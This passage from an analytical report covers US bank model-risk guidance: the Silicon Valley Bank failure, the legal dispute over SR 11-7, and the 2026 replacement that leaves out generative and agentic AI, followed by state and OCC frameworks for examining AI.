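Silicon Valley Bank made a change of this kind in April 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of the failure, the bank had intermittently exceeded its long-term limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. Managers responded by adopting "counterintuitive modeling assumptions" about the duration of deposits. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates. The bank also failed its own tests of whether it could meet heavy withdrawals, and according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, managers again changed the assumptions so that the measured risk fell.

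Anyone could demonstrate JPMorgan's spreadsheet error with a calculator, but Silicon Valley Bank's assumption about depositors was harder to disprove because nobody knows in advance when depositors will leave. Still, a validator could have compared the new assumption with the withdrawals the bank was already seeing, and asked why customers would stay longer just as other investments were starting to pay more. The change was a good occasion for the fresh validation that the 2011 guidance expected, because managers had an obvious interest in the result.

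### What the examiners knew

The Federal Reserve, Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 despite repeatedly noting weaknesses in how the bank managed risk, according to NJBIZ's *Closing Entry*. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers.

Examiners also had evidence of the specific danger. After a special report in June 2022, the Federal Reserve listed Silicon Valley Bank among the banks with the largest unrealized losses relative to their core capital, according to Kitco (2023). In August it downgraded the bank's governance and controls to deficient. The review found that the bank's own directors did not get a proper picture of its liquidity problems until November, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Unflinching’ Fed panel report reveals causes of Silicon Valley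 Bank’s downfall*.

In January 2023, supervisory staff were still planning to downgrade Silicon Valley Bank's rating for sensitivity to interest rates. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes a meeting that month at which nobody objected to the downgrade, and a briefing for the Board on 14 February that mentioned the bank by name. On 8 March the bank announced a plan to repair its finances. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March, 11 months after it had changed the deposit assumption.

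### Barr's explanation

The Federal Reserve (2023) published its review on 28 April, seven weeks after the failure. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review. He blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had done too little about the ones they identified.

Barr traced part of this to the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of 2018. The law raised the asset threshold at which stricter standards automatically applied to banks from $50 billion to $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve decide what to require of banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve adopted "tailoring" rules that matched requirements to a bank's size and risk. As a result, Silicon Valley Bank had lower capital and liquidity requirements than it would have had under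 the old rules. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's conclusion that tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

Barr also argued that a change in the stance of supervisory policy had made supervision less effective. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a critical conclusion. That pressure would explain why a planned downgrade could take months. bankregblog wrote in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* that the review's most interesting conclusions were also its "most nebulous". The evidence does have weaknesses, since examiners who had missed a failure had a reason to blame their instructions, and Barr, who took office in July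 2022, was largely criticizing his predecessor's policies.

Between 2016 and 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent, Kitco reported. That left about 29 percent fewer supervisors for each dollar of assets. At Silicon Valley Bank, one examiner had to review interest-rate risk and investments. In some cases that examiner also had to cover liquidity and model risk management, all within two to three weeks. In that time, an examiner would struggle to question the assumptions in a single model, let alone judge whether the bank's own validators had done so. The 2011 guidance's expectations for models did not change after the 2018 law, but the Federal Reserve had less capacity to check whether banks met them.

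### The critics' explanation

Critics of the review doubted that looser rules were to blame. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* argued that the Federal Reserve should have named inflation and its own interest-rate increases as the third main cause, instead of the 2018 law. Rising rates explain why the losses appeared in 2022 but not why Silicon Valley Bank was so exposed, since they affected every bank that held long-term securities.

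A stronger objection is that examiners had plenty of findings but paid too much attention to process and too little to the risk that could destroy the bank. The economist Paul Kupiec (2023) told senators that the bank's regulatory filings made its condition obvious. Anyone who valued its securities at market prices could see by early March 2023 that it was probably insolvent, without stress tests or other complex models. The Federal Reserve mentions substantial supervisory work on the bank's information technology during these years, which may have been worthwhile but used staff time that could have gone to interest-rate risk. The Federal Reserve's inspector general concluded that examiners should have looked closely at what rising rates would do to the bank's securities, according to Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB’s Interest Rate Risk*.

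Unlike Barr's, this reading explains what happened before Congress loosened the law. The bank had been exceeding its interest-rate limits since 2017, and examiners rated its management satisfactory that year. Restoring the old thresholds would not by itself have made anyone act on those breaches. This reading also explains how a bank could collect 31 findings without changing course. With so many open at once, managers could work through the easier ones and report progress, and the review did find that the board often treated supervisory issues as a compliance matter.

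But by the summer of 2022 the Federal Reserve had identified Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate risk, using the kind of simple balance-sheet measure that Kupiec recommended. It had still not lowered the bank's interest-rate rating in January 2023, so misplaced attention can't explain the last nine months before the bank failed. Barr's account of cautious supervisors fits the delay better, although ordinary bureaucratic slowness might also have caused it.

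Barr's explanation implies a need for more staff and quicker escalation, while the critics' implies that examiners should issue fewer findings and limit them to serious financial risks. The OCC and the FDIC later adopted an approach close to the critics'. The deposit assumption would be a difficult case under the critics' remedy because it was a choice inside a model at a bank that was still reporting profits. An examiner who objected to it in April 2022 could easily have seemed to be quibbling about process, even though the objection would have exposed the bank's largest financial risk.

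## The dispute over the guidance's legal force and reach, 2017 to 2026

Republicans in Congress argued that the Federal Reserve had skipped a legal step when it issued the 2011 guidance. Bank lobbyists argued that examiners applied the guidance too widely and at too high a cost. The legal argument began in 2017 over a different document, which covered loans to heavily indebted companies.

### The Congressional Review Act and leveraged lending

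Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can overturn a federal agency's rule with a joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate and the president's signature. The agency then can't issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it. Agencies must send every new rule to both houses and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) before it takes effect. Bank regulators rarely submitted guidance because they did not think the Act covered it, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *GAO Determines Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance Is a Rule* (2017).

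Senator Pat Toomey asked the GAO whether they were right about the 2013 guidance on leveraged lending, meaning large loans that leave a company with a lot of debt relative to its cash flow. The three banking agencies had written that, in most industries, debt of more than six times a company's annual earnings (before interest, taxes and some accounting charges) raised concerns.

The agencies told the GAO that the leveraged lending guidance was only a statement of policy, which bound nobody and explained how they would use their discretion. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017) accepted that description but concluded that the guidance was still a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act takes its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules, and that definition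 includes statements that only interpret law or set out policy. Two of the Congressional Review Act's main sponsors had also said on the record that they meant it to cover such statements. The agencies had written in the guidance that it was not a rule, but the GAO held that an agency's own label doesn't determine whether something is one.

### The 2019 opinion on the model guidance

In February 2019, five Republican senators asked the GAO about four of the Federal Reserve's supervisory letters, including the 2011 guidance, according to American Banker's *GAO finds Obama-era Fed guidance should have been issued as rules*. The GAO answered that October in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7* (2019).

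The GAO first checked whether the guidance met the definition of a rule. A rule has to be a statement by an agency, and the Federal Reserve had issued the guidance. It has to concern the future, and the guidance covered how banks should manage their models from then on. It also has to implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy, and the guidance did this by setting out what the Federal Reserve expected under its power to keep banks safe and sound.

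The GAO then found that none of the Act's three exceptions applied. The first covers rules aimed at particular parties, but the guidance applied to every bank the Federal Reserve supervised. The second covers an agency's management of its own staff, which the guidance did not address. The third covers rules about an agency's own procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders' rights or obligations. The GAO reasoned that banks rely on models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold, so guidance that encouraged them to change how they managed those models had a substantial impact on them.

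The argument about impact is the weakest part of the GAO's opinion. It relies on a 1994 court decision about a government paper that changed how officials valued natural gas products, and therefore the royalties companies owed. The 2011 guidance did not change what anyone legally owed, but the conclusion probably holds even if the comparison doesn't, because a document on how banks should test their models is hard to describe as a rule about the Federal Reserve's own procedures. The Federal Reserve did not dispute the point. It told the GAO that its letters were not binding and that it was reviewing its obligations under the Act.

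In its opinion, the GAO found only that the Federal Reserve should have sent the guidance to Congress. It accepted that the guidance was nonbinding, whereas the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires public comment on binding rules. Senator Thom Tillis nevertheless praised the GAO for making the Federal Reserve follow that act, and American Banker ran a headline saying that the guidance "should have been issued as rules", though the GAO had decided neither point.

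The opinion had little immediate effect. The GAO cannot strike down a rule, and the Act largely prevents courts from reviewing whether an agency complied with it. Congress could have overturned the guidance, as it did in 2018 with a consumer regulator's bulletin on car loans, but Democrats controlled the House from January 2019. Examiners kept using the guidance, but its opponents now had an official finding that it was improperly issued, and they used that finding six years later.

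### What examiners could still do

In September 2018, between the two GAO opinions, the banking agencies said in a joint statement that guidance does not have the force of law and that they would not take enforcement action over violations of it. The statement was itself only guidance, so the agencies could withdraw it at any time. In November 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby for large banks, petitioned them to turn it into a regulation.

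The agencies did so in 2021, which made the promise binding on them. They refused the petition's other main request, to limit matters requiring attention to violations of law and demonstrably unsafe practices. An examiner could therefore still criticize poor validation, as long as she explained what was wrong with it. If she found that a bank had not validated its car-loan model for three years, she could write that nobody had checked whether the model still worked and that the bank might be underpricing its loans. She could mention the 2011 guidance as an example of sound practice, but could not write that the bank had failed to comply with it. The 2021 rules probably changed the wording of such findings more than their substance.

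Banks had strong reasons to act on these findings. The Bank Policy Institute's *The Bank Examination Problem, and How to Fix It* (2024) explains that examiners rate a bank's management from 1 (best) to 5, and that unfixed findings can be the main grounds for a 3. A 3 can restrict the parent company's non-bank businesses, raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and in effect rule out mergers, so poor validation could block a merger even if it never led to a fine. The institute also reported that banks rarely appeal because they fear retaliation. Public law and policy set out the penalties for a 3, but the claim about appeals is hard to check because examination findings are confidential.

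### Models and "non-models"

In November 2025, 15 House Republicans, led by Financial Services Committee chairman French Hill, objected to the guidance's reach in a letter to the three agencies, saying that examiners applied it to tools that were not models. They traced the problem to a sentence in the 2011 guidance saying that qualitative methods, though outside its scope, "should also be subject to a rigorous control process". According to the letter, examiners took this to mean compliance with the guidance.

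The dispute was especially sharp over software that looks for money laundering. Chartis' *Model Risk in Anti-Money Laundering Programs* reports that many people in the field think these systems should not be called models, because models have to meet higher standards. For example, a bank might flag any customer who makes three cash deposits just under $10,000 in a week. Listing this program in the model inventory and fully validating it seem excessive, because it only counts deposits and estimates nothing. But the choice of three deposits and one week rests on a guess about how criminals behave. If the guess is wrong, the bank will miss criminals, and only a test would reveal the mistake.

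If the complaint is accurate, the guidance became stricter in practice while its text stayed the same. Mahoney and Thelen would call this conversion. It is evidence against the idea that oversight simply weakens over time, although the stricter application also gave opponents a reason to demand repeal.

### The campaign for repeal

The Bank Policy Institute called for the repeal of the guidance in April 2025, according to the Risk.net article *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*. It made a milder request that October, after the White House asked which regulations were holding back AI. The institute replied that the 2011 guidance was poorly suited to modern AI systems and was delaying tools that banks needed to detect fraud. It asked the agencies to update and narrow the guidance, stop applying it automatically to low-risk or advisory AI tools, and judge banks by outcomes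 instead of checklists, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*.

Delay is a reasonable worry with fraud because criminals change their methods quickly. If validating a fraud model took four to eight weeks, as it did for stress-test models, criminals might have changed their methods again before the model went live. But the 2011 guidance allowed banks to use a model before finishing validation, subject to safeguards. The complaint is therefore stronger against banks and examiners who ignored that exception than against the guidance itself.

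In an earlier comment on AI, the Bank Policy Institute had used the guidance to oppose special regulations for AI, arguing that they would be counterproductive and that model risk requirements already applied to every bank process, with or without AI. In an October 2025 letter, the American Bankers Association pointed out that "banks are subject to model risk management guidance" to show that regulators already supervised banks' use of AI, as ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. The first recommendation in the same letter was to update that guidance, according to FindKnowDo's *Bankers Urge Principles-Based Approach to AI Regulation; Preemption of State Law*. These two positions are compatible if the aim is to improve the guidance, but they are much harder to reconcile with repeal, which would remove the safeguard that made new AI rules seem unnecessary.

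The lobby did not object to guidance as a legal form. The OCC also has enforceable governance standards for large banks. The Bank Policy Institute and another trade group asked the OCC to withdraw them or else reissue them as "nonbinding supervisory guidance", according to FindKnowDo's *Trade Groups Call for Rescission of OCC Heightened Risk Governance Standards*.

Hill and his colleagues wanted the agencies to rescind the model guidance immediately, along with the leveraged lending guidance and two other documents. They cited both GAO opinions and said that regulators had still not sent the model guidance to Congress. They also argued that most of the models banks use, other than those for financial reporting and capital adequacy, pose no material financial risk and should not concern examiners. That may be true of most models, but Silicon Valley Bank's deposit model served neither purpose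 and hid the risk that brought down the bank. Hill and his colleagues wanted any new guidance to be narrower, and they wanted the agencies to publish it for comment and submit it to Congress.

### What the guidance cost

Hill's letter said the guidance had imposed "large costs" but gave no figure. The best industry numbers cover all compliance. At the end of 2023 the Bank Policy Institute surveyed its members, which generally have more than $100 billion in assets. Senior executives at the average bank spent 42 percent of their time on compliance and examiners' demands, and directors spent 44 percent. The institute reported that these shares had risen by 75 and 63 percent since 2016, which implies earlier shares of about 24 and 27 percent. One member, M&T Bank, estimated that its yearly regulatory compliance cost rose from $90 million in 2010 to $440 million in 2016.

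These are the banks' own estimates. The survey's definition of compliance also covers consumer protection, securities law and many other areas, so the figures cannot show what repealing the model guidance would save. Chartis estimated that the cost of model compliance had increased tenfold but gave no supporting data.

The largest banks had an average of 115 validators in RMA's 2024 survey. Assuming each cost $250,000 a year, the department would cost roughly $29 million a year, or about a hundredth of one percent of assets for a bank with $250 billion in assets. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on its credit portfolio in 2012, so a department of this size would pay for itself if it prevented a loss one-fiftieth as large every four years. This estimate excludes the time developers spend on documentation and the profit a bank gives up while a useful model waits for approval. Those costs could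 easily exceed the validators' salaries.

### Why the banks' own model-risk chiefs disagreed

According to the Risk.net article, senior model risk executives at US banks opposed the repeal their industry's lobby sought, and said they wanted consistent supervision and audit of models. Self-interest is an obvious explanation, since the guidance had turned a handful of validators into large departments, whose heads had reason to fear for their budgets if it was repealed. A trade association answers to the banks' top executives, who pay for those departments and hear business managers complain about delays.

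The guidance also gave validators influence inside the bank. A validator who wants to stop a profitable model has to overrule people who earn more money for the bank than she does. Being able to say that examiners will ask about the model helps her. At JPMorgan in 2012, traders pressured reviewers even though the guidance was in force.

Repeal would not have stopped examiners and auditors from asking about models either, but without a common text each might have applied a different standard. A model-risk chief could therefore think that examiners overreached and still want to keep the guidance, since it was the best evidence of what examiners were supposed to ask for. When the agencies replaced it in April 2026, a model risk executive told Risk.net that everybody was "in a state of mass confusion". But *Hopes, fears and ‘mass confusion’* also found banks that were glad to decide which models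 to review first.

There seems to be no poll of model-risk chiefs, so it is unclear how widely they shared this view. Still, the episode helps test Hacker's idea that policies last when organized groups benefit from them. Validation departments were large, expensive and in favor of the guidance, but they worked for companies whose lobby wanted it gone. Employees in that position can talk to a trade magazine but are unlikely to lobby Congress against their employers.

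### Relief for community banks

Small banks complained instead that examiners held them to standards written for large banks. In October 2025, OCC Bulletin 2025-26 clarified that the agency's guidance does not require community banks to validate their models every year, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. The same month, the community bank lobby ICBA (2025) asked the White House for model risk standards that scale with the bank.

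The bulletin mostly corrected a misreading of the 2011 guidance, which had asked for an annual review, not an annual validation. If small banks were paying for a full validation every year because examiners seemed to expect it, the OCC was right to stop them. The danger is that some banks will drop the annual review as well. The ProSight Financial Association's *Model Risk Framework for Medium-Sized and Small Banks* (2025) found that the largest banks had improved their model risk management dramatically since 2011, while smaller ones had made slower progress even as they used more models. The relief therefore went to the banks whose validation was least developed, though a failure at any one of them would do less damage than one at a large bank.

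### A higher bar for supervisory criticism

The lobby's most important success concerned the model guidance only indirectly. In 2024 the Bank Policy Institute again asked for a regulation that reserved matters requiring attention for problems serious enough to count as unsafe or unsound in court. Regulators had refused this request when they adopted the 2021 rules. The institute pointed out that only one of Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings concerned interest-rate risk, and concluded that the bank had "too many examiners, not too few".

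The OCC and the FDIC proposed such a regulation in October 2025, and the resulting August 2026 regulation is now in force. Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that it raises the standard for examiners' criticism and limits how far back they can look at past conduct. The Federal Reserve had already issued guidance in late 2025 telling its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks.

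Examinations are also becoming less frequent for some banks. As many as 188 more community banks may qualify under a recent housing law for an examination every 18 months instead of every 12, according to *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (Sanneh, 2026). Each would then have a third fewer examinations. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told staff that she planned to shrink the Board's supervision and regulation division by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. Most of the Federal Reserve's examiners work for its regional Reserve Banks, so the plan would not cut examinations by the same proportion.

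The new standard is particularly hard to apply to model validation. Suppose borrowers are still repaying on schedule at the bank that has not validated its car-loan model for three years. To issue a matter requiring attention, an OCC or FDIC examiner now generally has to show that the lapse has caused material financial harm or can reasonably be expected to. But the missing validation would have shown whether the model is likely to cause losses. Unless the examiner can show the danger some other way, she can only make a supervisory observation, which the bank is free to ignore. If the model later fails in a recession, she will not have the evidence until the bank is already losing money.

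The regulation's supporters could answer that a model important enough to threaten the bank will usually show other signs of trouble, and that examiners with fewer trivial findings to pursue will have time to notice them. But Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the regulators to scrap the new limits because they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with growing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

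## The 2026 replacement of the guidance and its exclusion of generative AI

On 17 April 2026 the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the OCC replaced the 2011 guidance with a text less than half as long. They also withdrew most of the related guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, rescinded the agency's handbook chapter on model risk, its 1997 bulletin on credit scores and a 2021 statement on software for detecting money laundering.

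In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), supervision director Randall Guynn attributed the revision to advances in modeling and to fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback. Neither he nor the OCC gave a figure for the old guidance's cost or an example of a duty that had proved useless.

### The two texts compared

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance | Change |
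|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered: banks | No asset threshold at the Federal Reserve or the OCC; $1 billion at the FDIC | Mainly banks above $30 billion, plus smaller ones with significant exposure to model risk | Weaker |
| Who is covered: models | Quantitative methods of any complexity, including those that start from expert opinion | "Complex" quantitative methods, but not simple arithmetic, fixed rules, or generative and agentic AI | Weaker |
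| What is tested: the harm | "Adverse consequences", including damage to a bank's reputation | "Adverse financial consequences" | Weaker |
| How often | A review of each model at least once a year | No interval | Weaker |
| Use before validation | Temporary exceptions, with safeguards such as a deadline | Possible for reasons such as "an urgent business need", with limits or closer monitoring | Slightly weaker |
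| Who tests | People with "a degree of independence", whose pay and workplace culture support them | Experts with "sufficient independence"; quality depends on rigor "rather than on organizational structure" | Somewhat weaker |
| Who can stop use | Risk-control staff can restrict a model, and a seriously deficient one stays out of use | Experts with the standing "to effect any change", but no stated power to restrict a model | Weaker |
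| What follows from non-compliance | No stated penalty | No supervisory criticism, but possible action over unsafe practices | Mixed |

The wording also became less directive. In 2011 the agencies wrote throughout about what banks "should" do. In the 2026 guidance, "should" appears only once, in the footnote that excludes generative AI. Elsewhere the FDIC and the other agencies describe what "sound practice involves". The agencies once told banks to keep an inventory of their models, and they now call this "common industry practice". The 2011 guidance had a section on the duties of directors and senior managers, but the 2026 guidance mentions neither group.

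The 2026 guidance keeps much of the 2011 guidance. Banks are still generally expected to validate a model before first using it, and the checks still include examining its logic, comparing its forecasts with what happened and monitoring it once it is in use. The agencies still want banks to check vendors' models and to consider how models that share an assumption might fail together. They also kept effective challenge, but changed its three conditions from competence, incentives and influence to expertise, independence and standing.

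### The case for each reading

Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, argues that the 2026 replacement was a correction. It says examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law, and many people found the guidance too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. On this view, the agencies restored flexibility that the old text had always allowed. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation.

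American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that welcome but expresses more concern. It accepts that the 2011 guidance fit language models poorly and was slowing their use. But it objects that the agencies removed a framework created because banks had trusted unchallenged models before 2008, and put nothing in its place.

Each side is right about some of the changes. They are better described as correction where the agencies dropped work that rarely finds anything, and as erosion where they dropped a check on models that can cause a bank to fail.

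### Banks and models left out

The threshold rose from $1 billion to $30 billion only for banks under the FDIC. The Federal Reserve and the OCC previously had no threshold, though the change is commonly described as a rise from $1 billion for all banks.

The change is easy to defend for a $500 million bank with two vendor models. A $25 billion bank may build its own models of property loans and interest-rate risk, and must now decide whether it falls under an exception for banks whose models are prevalent and complex. The OCC adds to the uncertainty by describing the guidance as "applicable to all community banks", subject to its limitations. The threshold therefore looks like a correction for the smallest banks and a weakening of oversight for those just under $30 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with well over $100 billion in assets, would still have been covered.

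The narrower definition of a model settles the argument over anti-money-laundering software. A program that only counts suspicious cash deposits follows a fixed rule, so it is no longer a model. The bank still needs to test the rule, but it can use a sample of past cases instead of a full validation. Excluding such programs is a reasonable correction.

JPMorgan's experience makes the exclusion of simple arithmetic calculations "such as those found within spreadsheets" more troubling. The bank's value-at-risk model rested on statistical theory and would still count as a model today, but its worst fault was in simple spreadsheet arithmetic. A careful validator would check the spreadsheet along with the theory, but a manager who wanted it left alone could now cite the guidance. The agencies also don't define "complex", and some banks were already avoiding validation by calling their models something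 else.

The word "financial" is a less obvious change from the 2011 guidance, which counted adverse consequences of any kind. The new text's examples are financial loss, errors in financial statements and flawed financial or risk decisions, all of them harms to the bank. Suppose the car-loan model wrongly turns away good borrowers from one town. The bank loses a little profit and may never notice, while the borrowers go without loans. Laws against lending discrimination still give them some protection. The change would matter much more if AI rules copied it, since an AI developer's mistakes can mostly harm other people.

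### Timing and independence

Banks were already validating riskier models more often. In a 2025 survey by ProSight, 57 percent of the banks that sort models into three tiers of risk fully validated the riskiest ones every two years, and 63 percent reviewed them every year. About half validated the middle tier every three years, and 37 percent validated the lowest tier every five years.

Suppose a bank on this schedule has 400 models: 60 in the top tier, 140 in the middle and 200 at the bottom. It performs about 117 full validations a year. The 2011 guidance also called for a lighter annual review of all 400. If each review takes two days, they occupy three or four people full-time, and half of that time goes to bottom-tier models, which hardly matter. Dropping those reviews would be sensible, although it would save fewer than two salaries. But the agencies also removed the annual minimum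 for the top tier, where keeping it would have taken only about half of one employee's time.

The 2011 guidance also allowed banks to use a model before validation was complete. The 2026 guidance still calls for banks to tell the people affected and limit the model's use in the meantime, but it no longer calls for a validation deadline, so a temporary exception can become permanent unnoticed. "Urgent business need" is also how a trading desk would describe its reason for using a model early, and JPMorgan's traders would have said the same of their new model in January 2012.

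The sentence about organizational structure deserves only some of the attention it has received. Taken alone, it is a blunter version of the 2011 advice to judge independence by "actions and outcomes".

The loss of the passages on pay and culture is more serious, because they explained how a bank could make validators independent in practice. The FDIC and the other agencies still mention conflicts of interest that arise from "misalignment of incentives" between developers and validators, and they advise clear roles and accountability. But a validator with a clearly defined role can still have a bonus that depends on how many models she approves. The new text has no warning against that, and it is hard to see what burden the old warning imposed.

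The 2026 guidance also gives internal audit a smaller role. The 2011 guidance expected auditors to check the validators, while the 2026 guidance describes what auditors would generally do "in cases where" a bank includes them in its model risk practices. Yet the Federal Reserve now wants greater reliance on internal audit when a bank fixes a problem and examiners close the matter, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve overhauls its approach to supervision*. Risk managers warned that the US was substituting auditors for supervisors and that this could compromise independence, as Xiao (2026) reported in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*. Internal auditors are bank employees, so if they are to do some of the examiners' work, the guidance should probably have expected more of them.

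### Stopping a model and punishing a bank

The 2011 guidance gave control staff the authority to restrict a seriously deficient model. Under the new text, a model that performs badly "may warrant" adjustment or redevelopment, depending on the bank's own policy. Experts who challenge a model still need enough standing to get it changed, which matters because influence was what the reviewers at JPMorgan most lacked. But a validator in a dispute with a profitable business unit can no longer cite a sentence about her authority, only a definition. The loss of that authority is the clearest case of erosion among the changes, because the authority imposed no burden unless a model was bad.

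The statement that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism" is legally among the smallest changes, though it sounds like the largest. The agencies had already bound themselves to the same position in 2021 regulations, which they cite in a footnote. If examiners were still treating the guidance as law five years later, it was fair to remind them.

Under the same footnote, supervisors can still act against "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". This makes the 2026 guidance firmer than its predecessor, which had dropped a similar warning from the 2000 bulletin. In August, however, the OCC and the FDIC defined unsafe practices more narrowly, in terms of material financial harm, so the footnote now covers less than it did in April, although its wording has not changed.

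The OCC also revised its enforcement policy and may now escalate enforcement against a large or complex bank over practices that would not bring a similar response at a community bank, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*.

### Practice since April

There is little evidence yet that banks validate their models less. Risk.net reported at the time that the new text confused some model-risk staff and that some banks welcomed the discretion. In a 2026 industry survey, banks said they were still short of validators. That does not suggest deep cuts, though a department can stay understaffed while its work shrinks.

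There is also some reason to expect little change in practice. In October 2025, the OCC told community banks that they need not validate every model annually. The head of model risk at one community bank told ProSight that examiners had never required them to: "This just codifies the policy." If the same is true of larger banks, the 2026 guidance may describe what they already do.

The next survey like the one in 2025 will show how banks have responded to the change. A fall in validations of low-risk models would mean banks are using their new freedom as the agencies intended. But if the share that review their riskiest models every year fell well below 63 percent, the protection would have weakened along with the text of the guidance. The resulting losses would still take time to appear, because borrowers keep repaying badly modeled loans until a recession.

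### The footnote on generative AI

A footnote to the guidance's definition of a model excludes generative AI, which produces text, code or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as sending payments. The agencies' only explanation was that these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants.

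The novelty of generative AI is a weak reason to leave it out of the guidance. The OCC issued its 1997 bulletin because some banks were struggling with credit scores. A better reason is that detailed advice on language models might be out of date within a year. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, interprets the agencies as saying that definitive guidance is impractical while the technology changes this quickly, and adds that banks still have to address the risks. But the 2011 guidance was mostly about principles, such as testing a system before using it and having somebody with no stake in the result do the testing, and these do not depend on how the system works.

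The footnote took something away only for uses that the 2011 guidance had covered. A language model that reads a loan application and returns a 4 percent chance of default was plainly a model in the regulators' sense, but one that drafts emails arguably never was, because it produces no quantitative estimate. A complaint in American Banker's piece is that applying the old guidance to language models was slowing their deployment, which would have been unlikely if banks had thought the guidance irrelevant. So for some uses the exclusion is a rollback, because regulators deliberately removed an expectation that banks had been trying to meet.

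The exclusion also draws an odd boundary, because the guidance covers a conventional statistical formula for estimating defaults but not a generative model that replaces it and does the same job less transparently. For the generative model, the bank's own practices "should guide" its controls. This gives a careless bank one less reason to validate the new model, though a cautious bank will do so anyway.

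Agents raise a further difficulty because they often work in chains, with one agent's output becoming the next one's input. American Banker cites a finding by the company Galileo AI that a single compromised agent corrupted 87 percent of downstream decisions within four hours. Under the guidance, banks should consider "interactions and dependencies among models", but a footnote excludes agents, the systems that may most need this principle.

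Banks have private reasons to be careful. Insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from standard liability policies since January, according to the same piece, and vendors' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees. If a bank pays $2 million a year for an agent that misdirects $50 million, it can recover at most $2 million from the vendor. The risk of such losses should make banks more cautious, although banks also bore their own losses before 2008 and that did not prevent the crisis.

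Federal officials have shown more interest in limiting the burden of oversight than in writing guidance for generative AI. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve wants lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman*. In April, the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future", but it is unclear whether they did. Such a request only gathers comments, so it would have been at most a first step toward new guidance.

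### The state examiners' guide

On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the national association of state bank regulators, released a guide to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and licensed nonbank firms such as lenders, Targeted News Service reported. The guide covers generative AI, which was still outside federal model-risk guidance, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

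*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the guide as a set of questions, documents to request and risk tiers that examiners "may use". State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks by number, though most of the very largest banks have national charters. The guide therefore reaches many of the small and mid-sized banks that the federal guidance now generally leaves out. *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by November the states were moving AI into routine supervision and telling banks how they were expected to document its use.

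In September, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system and urged it to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some of the tools they need to make sure these systems operate safely.

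### The OCC's examiner framework

On 4 November the OCC followed with its own framework, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the federal government's new name for AI. In *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters that regulators had already been asking banks about their advanced models, the limits they set and how they monitor them. The OCC thus put into writing what examiners had already begun to do.

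The framework has sixteen components, from data and privacy to testing and independent challenge. Its main idea is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a basic rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This example fits poorly with the April guidance, which does not count a fixed set of rules as a model.

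The OCC writes that higher-consequence uses "may warrant" more direct human oversight and "more independent validation". It puts independent challenge in the same component as internal audit, as one source of evidence that controls keep working. But the scope, frequency and independence of this work "may be adapted" to a system's consequences, its rate of change and its reliance on outside suppliers, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

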